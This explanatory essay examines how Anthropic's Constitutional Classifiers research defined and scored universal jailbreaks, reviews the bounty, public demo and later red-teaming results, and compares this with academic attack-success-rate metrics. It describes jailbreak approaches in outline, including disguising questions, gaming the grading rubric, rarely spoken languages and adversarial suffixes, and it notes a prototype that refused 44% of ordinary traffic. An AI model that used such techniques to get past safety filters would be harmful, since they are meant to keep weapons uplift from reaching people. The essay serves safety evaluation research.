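# What Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers research counted as a meaningful jailbreak

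## What did Anthropic count as a jailbreak, and why?

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude AI models from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic published the method in early 2025, along with the results of a two-month test in which it offered outsiders money to get past the filters. Its researchers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question about these weapons. Some participants got forbidden answers, but none found a universal jailbreak.

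A jailbreak, generally, is an input or method that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around the training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that announced the work, gives very long prompts and prompts with unusual capitalisation as examples. Researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and as far as Anthropic knew, nobody had yet deployed a fully robust deep-learning model.

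Anthropic had also committed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, a voluntary framework that ties the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows that version 2.0, from October 2024, was in force when the classifiers paper came out, and that Anthropic was by then already planning real-time filters on prompts and answers. The history lists no changes to the deployment requirements between that version and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Under those requirements, as version 2.2 states them, a model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic may release such a model only if its safeguards meet the "ASL-3 Deployment Standard"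 (ASL stands for AI Safety Level), and otherwise it must restrict deployment.

To meet the standard, Anthropic has to test the system through red-teaming, in which people attack it on purpose. The tests must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other tools they could use. The word "consistently" leaves room for an occasional leak. The policy sets no number of red-teaming hours and no pass-fail line, according to a footnote, so the researchers had to decide for themselves what would count as a failure. The first model Anthropic released under the standard was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

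### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, which puts one filter in front of the model and another behind it. Both filters are language models. The first, the input classifier, judges the user's prompt. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code between user and model, since a coded answer might get past a filter that receives only answers.

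After each token (word fragment) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Text the user has already seen can't be withdrawn, so a late cut is a partial failure. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version of the filters on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and found that harmful information got out before the cut in 1.17% of attempts.

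The "constitution" in the name is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, it permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The researchers gave these rules to a helpful-only model, a version of Claude trained to answer everything, and had it write many example questions and answers in each category. They then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the result. If a new danger turns up, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

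Adding examples generated from the list of harmless content improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because the researchers set the blocking threshold by how many harmless requests the filter blocks, so a filter that better recognizes harmless requests can use a stricter threshold.

Anthropic has since changed the design. A filter that sees only the answer misses answers that look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair of filters with one that judges the answer together with the prompt. In their final version, a check that uses very little compute screens every exchange using the guarded model's internal activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. Their grading of jailbreaks is mostly the same as in 2025.

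### The definition and the person behind it

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards on the "vast majority" of questions in one domain and extracts highly detailed, specific harmful information. They write that it effectively turns the model into one without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic calls "non-universal", works only on some questions.

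The definition is easiest to understand by picturing someone without expertise who wants to carry out a long scientific process and needs the model to make up for what they don't know. The paper focuses on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that such a person gains from a model beyond what other tools already give. The authors argue that serious uplift requires reliable answers, help with the vast majority of the person's questions, and specific detail rather than general knowledge.

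Reliability comes first because this person cannot check the science. An expert who gets ten answers, three of them wrong, can throw out the three, but a novice can't tell which ones are wrong and may be worse off than with no answers at all. This matters for jailbroken models because the tricks that fool a filter often make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. Given the large difference between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues say attackers can probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

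Coverage matters because the process has many steps and the novice needs help with most of them, while an expert stuck on one point may need only one answer. Detail matters because textbooks and encyclopedias already contain general descriptions of dangerous processes, so a model that repeats them adds little. The novice lacks the specific instructions that make each step work.

In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It also says a jailbreak gives more uplift when it covers more questions and damages the answers less. Universality and detail are therefore matters of degree, and the researchers chose where to separate universal jailbreaks from narrow ones.

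The same report describes a small experiment relevant to the detail condition. Anthropic gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. A third had only internet search, a third had a helpful-only model, and a third had a safeguarded model plus a tool that ran a working jailbreak on it. Biosecurity specialists scored the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the trial detected no advantage for the jailbreak group over the internet search group.

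That is decent evidence that getting past the safeguards and getting useful help are different things. It is also eight people per group and one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak degrades the model this much. (Technical problems also meant that the jailbreak group got an extra day, which if anything should have helped them.)

In its May 2025 announcement of the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic wrote that the measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to stop people from extracting single pieces of commonly available information. Someone who gets one forbidden answer from Claude has jailbroken it in the ordinary sense, but has not necessarily shown that the measures failed at their stated purpose.

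### Turning the definition into a score

"Highly detailed" is not something a computer can check, so Sharma and colleagues needed a procedure. For the bounty, the invited two-month programme on the platform HackerOne, they chose ten CBRN questions and proceeded roughly like this:

1. They collected five answers to each question from a helpful-only model, to see what an answer without safeguards looks like.
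2. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer by topic, typically 8 to 18 topics, and merged the five lists into one rubric that kept mainly what most of the answers had in common. Its instructions were to leave out words from the question itself, and most general knowledge and safety advice.
3. An automated grader, again a language model, compared a participant's answer with the rubric and gave one point for each topic on which it found at least one of the listed phrases or a close equivalent.
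4. The researchers compared that score with the average score of the helpful-only answers.

The last step is necessary because even helpful-only answers don't cover the whole merged rubric. Most cover about two-thirds of it. Under the half-detail threshold, which decided the payouts, an answer counted as jailbroken if it scored at least half of the helpful-only average. Suppose a rubric has twelve topics and the average helpful-only answer covers eight. The pass mark is then four, a third of the rubric. (The paper's separate automated tests used a lower bar still.)

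In practice, the threshold varied by question. The public demo in February 2025 had eight chemical-weapons questions, and Anthropic later published their pass marks alongside the helpful-only averages. The pass mark was about 42% of the average on one question and about 91% on another. Because the scores are so small, rounding could explain some of this spread, but not all of it.

Sharma and colleagues also report results at a stricter "similar detail" threshold, where an answer has to match the helpful-only answers. This is closer to the wording of the definition. Still, I would put less weight on it than on the lower bar, 

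because participants earned their money at half the detail and had little reason to push an answer further. A low count at the stricter threshold partly reflects where they stopped.

The rubric can also be gamed because it gives points for key phrases, and participants worked this out. Many of the best-scoring submissions replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vague, harmless ones, or produced very long answers that were bound to include some of the listed phrases. Sharma and colleagues reviewed these by hand and judged many of them much less useful than a helpful-only answer. They had an interest in that judgement because they built the filters, but one of the samples they print, which scored 5 out of 12, does look like a generic laboratory procedure.

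An answer that describes a different but workable route would also be misjudged, because it would share few phrases with the rubric and score badly. And since answers are compared with another model's answer, a high score shows agreement with that model, even though that model may be wrong.

Reliability is the condition that matters most to a novice, but it gets the least attention. The grader scored the answers participants chose to submit and did not measure how often the same prompt would work again.

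The definition also refers to the "vast majority" of queries, but in the bounty Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten questions. A method that answered nine would fit the definition and fail the test. Cunningham and colleagues later restate the 2025 definition more weakly, as covering "a majority of target queries", but in their results they still call an attack universal only if it answers all eight of their questions. They did add an intermediate category, the "high-risk vulnerability", for any attack that answers more than five of the eight at half detail. This seems like an improvement, since it records near misses that an all-or-nothing count leaves out.

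The all-ten rule makes it harder for an attacker to succeed, and so easier for Anthropic to report that nobody did. The half-detail threshold has the opposite effect. One argument for the all-ten rule is that a process fails if any step fails. But a person missing one answer in ten can look for it elsewhere, and the "vast majority" wording allows for that, unlike the all-ten rule.

### The uplift model

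In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial protection might be enough. In the model, a person must complete all N steps of a process. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, 50% of the time if it has half that detail, and 5% of the time if it has less than half.

For the guarded system, Anthropic used the results of its most successful red teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all submissions. It assumed a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 without safeguards.

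For a single step that is a small difference. Over many steps it compounds, because the ratio between the two chances of success is (0.95 / 0.77) to the power N:

| Steps | Success without safeguards | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | about 8 times |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |

For 50 steps, the paper reports a median reduction of 100,000, larger than the 36,000 from this arithmetic. The paper's figure is probably larger because it is a median of samples from the model. A few lucky attackers who get full answers to most of their questions raise the average success rate but not the median.

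Some of the inputs favor the attacker. The figures come from the best of more than a hundred participants, who got feedback from the grader that a real attacker wouldn't have, and in the model, the filters never block a step completely. The authors call the model illustrative and list its simplifications: real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, success comes in more than three grades, and people can recover from mistakes by asking again.

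The reduction is much smaller if the novice can recover from mistakes. Suppose the novice notices every failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it. The chance of completing a step rises to about 94.7% with the classifiers and 99.75% without them, and over 50 steps the reduction falls from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold. This overestimates the attacker's chances, since filters that handled a question well once will probably handle it well again. Even so, the headline figure depends heavily on the novice being unable to tell when a step has failed. That assumption may be fair for a subtle error in an answer, but it is less plausible for a step that visibly produces nothing.

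The model's assumption that success on one question has no bearing on the next matters just as much. A universal jailbreak breaks this assumption because the same method works across questions. In the extreme case, an attacker has a 60% chance of holding a method that gets full answers to everything and otherwise gets only half-detailed ones. The reduction over 50 steps is then a factor of about 1.7. The compounding therefore protects people only as long as no universal jailbreak is available, which is the best argument in the paper for looking for universal jailbreaks in particular.

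The ratio is most impressive at 50 steps, but an attacker would probably not finish a process that long even with an unguarded model, where the chance of failure is over 90%. In this mathematical model, the classifiers prevent the most successes at around eight steps, where they cut the attacker's chance of success from 66% to 12%.

The argument barely applies to harms that need only one or two answers. Anthropic concedes in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. It considers such threats less likely than the long projects it planned for and "provisionally excluded" them from its main analysis, though it notes that the classifiers are meant to block those requests too. It also says it is somewhat uncertain about an intermediate case, in which a person quickly gets a good plan from the model and then spends months carrying it out without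 further help. The project would still have dozens of steps, but the classifiers would check only the first few.

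## What did the tests find under that definition?

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the bounty. One team found one in the public demo that followed, and attackers have found more in later versions of the classifiers.

### The bounty

Anthropic received about 800 applications for the bounty. Claude 3 Opus scored the applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people with high scores. Most had jailbroken models before, and some hunted bug bounties full time. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

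The participants attacked a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic told them how the system was built. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered at the half-detail threshold. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who filled in a survey about their hours.

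Anthropic usually gives the effort as "over 3,000" hours, which is the low end of its estimate. The mean is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person sent a query. They chose the block length to match the totals that 69 participants had reported in the survey, so the estimate is too high if those participants exaggerated. At the mean estimate, the bounty paid about $20 per hour, which is poor pay for skilled attackers. Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might find more powerful attacks with better incentives.

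Participants sent in 113 reports. The detailed results cover 85 of them, excluding 17 that were not applicable, nine that targeted the wrong domain and two that had newer versions. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, though nine contained answers to more than six. At the stricter "similar detail" threshold, no report contained answers to more than five, and the best participant reached six only when all of their reports were combined.

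Anthropic therefore paid for partial successes and published them, but did not call them universal. Each of the nine best reports contained answers to at least seven out of ten questions at half detail, which would satisfy the looser "majority" wording of the 2026 paper.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That is too much for a commercial chatbot, and a filter this strict also blocks many of the harmless-looking rephrasings that attackers rely on. So the bounty is decent evidence that classifiers can stop universal jailbreaks, but poor evidence that they can do so while refusing few enough ordinary requests to be usable. Sharma and colleagues built an improved version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone, but in their paper they tested it with automated attacks, not human attackers.

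### Results that Anthropic discounted

One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions, but Anthropic investigated and found a mistake in how it had deployed the system. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens, perhaps a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the deployment rather than the classifiers and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak.

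That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the classifiers can recognize dangerous content, since they had recognized it. But an attacker doesn't care which part of the system failed. The paper's definition refers to bypassing a model's safeguards, and the safeguards that Anthropic was actually running let the text through. Cunningham and colleagues later took a stricter line. They write that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks, and they call reliable infrastructure a security requirement. (The same mistake may have helped other participants too, in which case the classifiers did a little better than the published scores suggest.)

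Sharma and colleagues also discount many of the highest-scoring reports because of the rubric gaming. Besides reading the reports by hand, they sent a random 10% of the programme's queries to models with different levels of protection. Even a helpful-only model produced a half-detail answer only about 16% of the time. They attribute this to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so that the model was often answering a different question.

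This makes it more believable that many of the attacks weren't really requests for the dangerous information. But the sample includes all the failed experiments, so it reveals little about the nine best reports, for which the main evidence is still the authors' own reading. The main result doesn't depend on that reading, because no report reached ten even with the generous scores.

The questions also differed a lot in difficulty, with only four reports succeeding on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest. Since a universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, at most four reports could have qualified. A single hard question can decide the outcome of a test like this, and Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that real attackers would need answered.

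Together, the participants got half-detail answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues combined each individual's reports because, they say, people can combine different jailbreaks. But people can also share jailbreaks, and someone who had collected the best reports from all the participants would have had a method for each question.

Such a collection would be hard for a novice to use, because they would have to work out which jailbreak suits which question without a grader's help. Some of the answers also probably passed by gaming the grading. The collection might fail on an eleventh question, which a universal jailbreak should be able to handle. Still, the bounty shows only that no single report got all ten answers, not that the classifiers kept any of them from a determined group.

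### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It arranged the eight questions as levels and used an automated grader to determine whether an answer passed.

Anthropic reports that 339 jailbreakers made more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. According to a footnote, these 339 are only the people who passed at least one question, about 2.4% of the 13,960 who tried the demo. All users together made more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours. Four participants passed all eight questions, which is about one in 85 of the jailbreakers or one in 3,500 of everyone who tried. The one-in-85 figure is probably more useful, since many of the other visitors were presumably just curious.

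Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. According to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced on 9 February that someone had passed them all, but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the end of the next day there had been four full passes, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The five days before the first success are less impressive than they sound, and the hours worked are a better measure of how hard the task was. In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that the four needed an average of 50 hours each, and that none needed fewer than 33. Someone working between six and seven hours a day would take five days to reach 33 hours. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on 5 February, two days after the start.

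Anthropic then had to decide which of the four had used a universal jailbreak:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, had what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and for the last one he had to feed in parts of the answer.
- Valen Tagliabue, the first to pass all eight levels, and Andres Aldana did not meet the contest's criteria. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that these two had used several individual jailbreaks.

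The borderline ruling makes sense because the novice Anthropic has in mind wouldn't know enough to supply part of the answer. The other rulings are harder to assess because attackers adjust their prompts from one question to the next, and there is no natural boundary between adjusting a "strategy" and switching to a different jailbreak.

According to the safeguards report, all the successful participants needed at least three more hours for the last question after passing the first seven. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. These jailbreaks fell short of working "reliably" across a domain, so Anthropic may have been generous to the attackers when it called one of them universal.

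However, all four got passing answers to all eight questions. Whether they used one jailbreak or several matters less for assessing what information got out than for awarding the prizes. It matters more for what people could extract later, because someone else could reuse a universal jailbreak on new questions.

Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first full pass, which Tagliabue won, and $20,000 for the first universal one, which Ismailov and Asanova won. Anthropic added prizes for the other two, which brought the total to $55,000.

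The passing answers were less detailed than those of a helpful-only model. Averaged over the eight questions, their rubric scores were about 69% of the helpful-only scores. The helpful-only scores were much higher on seven of the questions, not "consistently much higher" as Anthropic writes. On the second question, the passing answers averaged 4.8 and the helpful-only answers 4.4. An answer needed four points to pass that question, so the 4.8 average excludes weaker answers. As in the bounty, participants had little reason to improve an answer that had passed, and Anthropic thinks this explains much of the gap.

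The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if regraded. Most affected participants resubmitted. Anthropic also checked the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, because they were the most likely to have missed a full pass because of a grading error. The count of four full passes therefore seems reliable.

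Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier than real misuse. The first is that participants learned from the grader within moments whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which is slow and difficult. This is a strong point because the successful participants used a lot of feedback.

The second is that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. With a real product, Anthropic could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them and fix the weakness. According to the safeguards report, such fixes can often be made in one to ten days. That would help against an attacker who needs months of advice, if Anthropic notices, but less against someone who gets what they need in the first week.

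Real attackers also have some advantages. They aren't limited to seven days, and, as Anthropic's safeguards report acknowledges, the questions they need answered may be easier to jailbreak than the eight in the demo. The report adds that attackers will probably learn to deal with classifiers as these become more common.

### Later systems

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty on updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. On 22 May it moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. In its report on the ASL-3 protections that month, Anthropic said its bounty and other red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had identified fixes for them.

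A January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues compares four systems. The first is an implementation of the 2025 design, and the last is the final version. Because the systems received different amounts of red-teaming, the main measure is high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions) per thousand queries.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
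| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design (separate input and output filters) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single filter that sees prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

All four systems refuse less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic (last column), compared with 44% for the prototype. These results therefore come from filters that people could use, which addresses the main objection to the original bounty.

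They are also less favourable to the 2025 design. Four of the 13 attacks on it answered all eight questions at half detail, and the people who found them reported working for an average of 27 hours. Participants found one such attack on the single filter, after 100 hours. Anthropic's blog post about the new paper, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, apparently the one from the demo rather than any of these four.

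The average of 27 hours is also well below the 50 hours in the demo. Attackers may have improved, as Anthropic had predicted, or the classifiers may have been weaker. Anthropic had warned in May 2025 that its production classifiers were smaller than those in the demo and designed to raise fewer false alarms. The questions and rewards differed too, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed.

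The vulnerability counts are very small, so the steady progress that the table's rates suggest is uncertain. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would reveal about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The difference between the final version and the two before it could easily be luck. The combined results for the three newer systems are better evidence that the new approach helps, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the 2025 design's rate.

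The test conditions also changed between versions, so the results aren't entirely comparable. Starting with the two-stage version, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones, with a small bonus for each answer that reached 75% of the helpful-only model's detail. Most of these changes should have exposed the newer systems to stronger attacks, so their rates may understate how good they are. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the new questions were harder.

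The per-query rate can also mislead, because a script that sends thousands of useless variations lowers it without making the system any safer. Scripts presumably sent many of the final version's 198,000 queries, which arrived over an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute. It may be more informative that participants found only one high-risk vulnerability in that time, after 30 hours of work, and that no attack answered all eight questions at half detail.

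Cunningham and colleagues write that no single jailbreak of the two-stage version answered all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This threshold is stricter than the half-detail one they use for the other systems, so the claim is weaker than it looks. It doesn't rule out that one of the five high-risk attacks answered all eight questions at half detail.

According to a footnote to that sentence, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreaks from the bounty's 569,000 queries. Evidently a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks that more expert attackers can find, which is a reason for caution about the final version as well. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the same experts have tried to break it.

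## How does this differ from an attack success rate?

Most academic papers on jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader marks as successful. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical formula, in which a classifier marks the answers to N attack prompts aimed at a forbidden behaviour as 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the rate is the average of those marks. Anthropic instead checked whether each jailbreak, on its own, worked on every question.

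The same results can look very different under the two measures. In this invented example, researchers try four jailbreak strategies on the same ten questions, which makes 40 attempts:

| Strategy | Not a refusal | At least half detail | Full detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 70% | 40% | 7.5% |

The number of universal jailbreaks is zero, because even strategy A gets half-detail answers to only six of the ten questions.

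The table doesn't show which questions each strategy answers, and this matters a lot if the attacker can switch strategies. Suppose A gets half-detail answers to questions 1 to 6, B to questions 5 to 9, and C to questions 8 to 10. The attacker then has all ten answers without a universal jailbreak. But if B, C and D succeed only where A does, switching still leaves the attacker with only six answers. Researchers who count a question as jailbroken when any strategy works would therefore report a success rate between 60% and 100%, depending on the overlap.

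Switching jailbreaks between questions helps a great deal in practice. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for usefulness. No single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any of the three models. Taking the best jailbreak for each question raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99, although the highest of 37 scores is also the one most likely to be a grading error.

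### Prompts, attacks and tries

An attack success rate depends first on which prompts are used. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular collection, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model's handling of that one topic counts 24 times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026) looked at ten prompts about political activities, a category in which an earlier study had reported success rates above 80%, and found that only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

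Many prompts are also poor tests of uplift. One of the HarmBench researchers searched Google for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found answers to half of them. Souly and colleagues chose questions that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could check the answers and the questions would be safe to publish. Even a perfect score on those questions would therefore show no uplift in Anthropic's sense.

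The choice of attacks matters just as much. Zou, Wang and colleagues (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023) used an algorithm to find a single piece of text that makes a model comply with many harmful requests. They tuned it on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded 98% of the time on one small open model and 84% on another. This is probably the closest academic precedent for Anthropic's test, since it measures how many requests one attack works on. But the requests covered many kinds of harm, and any reasonable attempt at an answer counted as a success.

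When Zou and colleagues tried attacks tuned on open models against commercial ones, they reached a success rate of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The low rate mostly shows that these particular attacks didn't transfer to Claude 2. People who adapt their attacks to the system they are attacking, as the bounty participants did, are a harder test.

An attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that is about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which a team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The team had sampled 392 answers per question for its own method and only one for the older method.

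Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 harmful questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. Their grader counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the questions. The best jailbreak in a large earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. The number of tries may therefore explain much of the jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

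Rankings of attacks can change too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. On one small model, rewriting was ahead by 64% to 32%. After they gave the fictional scenario more tries and rewriting fewer, rewriting was behind by 16% to 66%. (They also reduced the number of separate searches that rewriting could run, so the number of tries may not explain all of the change.)

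Counting universal jailbreaks has the same problem. Bounty participants could experiment as much as they liked and submit their best answers, so a count of zero means little unless we know how many hours they spent trying.

### From non-refusals to useful answers

Early studies required little for an attack to count as successful. Zou and colleagues counted any "reasonable attempt" to carry out a harmful request, and noted that deciding this might take human judgement. Researchers often automated the decision by searching for phrases typical of refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of about 30 strings, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts gibberish as a success and complete instructions as a failure if they end with a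 warning that they are illegal.

Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens the model may write can shift the success rate measured by such a grader by up to 30%. For HarmBench they trained a classifier instead and checked that it could handle awkward cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies. It counts an answer as a success if the model did what the prompt asked or clearly tried to, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts.

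This rule is meant to separate a model's safety from its ability. It suits tests of whether safety training held, but it doesn't show whether the attacker got anything useful.

Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful the answers were. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and it showed a cut-off answer that looked like the start of real instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their grader, StrongREJECT, gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging ratings of how specific and how convincing it is.

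"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT's scores were 0.01 too high on average, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85. HarmBench's classifier did almost as well, even though its rule allows incorrect answers.

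However, a convincing answer can still be wrong. Anthropic's rubric grading can also be inaccurate, but it does catch fluent answers that leave out most of the content.

The success rate still depends heavily on the grader. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that attacks using rarely spoken languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when every non-refusal counted as a success, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. These attacks ranked first among eight methods on the first two measures and last on the third. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

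No grader was always the strictest. For the fictional scenario, the success rate was zero under the trained classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT criteria. The study covers three small open models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graders against independent human labels, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between graders.

Using the same grader doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if, for example, the grader has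 a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the grader makes different mistakes on it.

Some evidence suggests that rankings of models depend less on the choice of grader than rankings of attacks do. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword grader with a language-model grader across 79 models. The keyword grader reported more successes, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. Nguyen and colleagues also found the same model weakest overall with all three of their graders. So a success rate may be enough to show which of two models is easier to jailbreak. But Anthropic had to decide whether one system was safe enough to release, which depends on how often attacks succeed, and graders' results differ most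 on that.

### Anthropic's own success rates

Anthropic also published attack success rates. According to its announcement, 86% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded against Claude with only its safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the improved classifiers added. In their paper, Sharma and colleagues give the second figure as "less than 5%" and describe a set of 5,681 held-out attacks, so the samples may not be identical.

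For these tests, an answer had to cover at least 25% of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful ones. Language models also had to confirm that the answer wasn't a refusal and that it answered the original question. None of the researchers' methods of disguising requests got answers to all ten questions, so there were no universal jailbreaks on this set either.

The paper also reports a second, very different set of rates, measured on the random sample of bounty prompts. A safety-trained Claude without classifiers gave jailbroken answers only about 14% of the time. The input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.

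It seems odd that safety training alone should let through 86% of attacks in one test and 14% in another. (To add to the confusion, the paper also gives 14% as the share of synthetic attacks that this model blocked, which is just the other side of the 86%.) But the tests differed in at least three ways:

- **Prompts.** The researchers removed synthetic attacks that didn't work on a helpful-only model. The bounty sample had no such filter, so failed experiments stayed in.
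- **Thresholds.** The bounty sample used the half-detail threshold, which is stricter than 25% of the topics.
- **Models.** The synthetic attacks targeted a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

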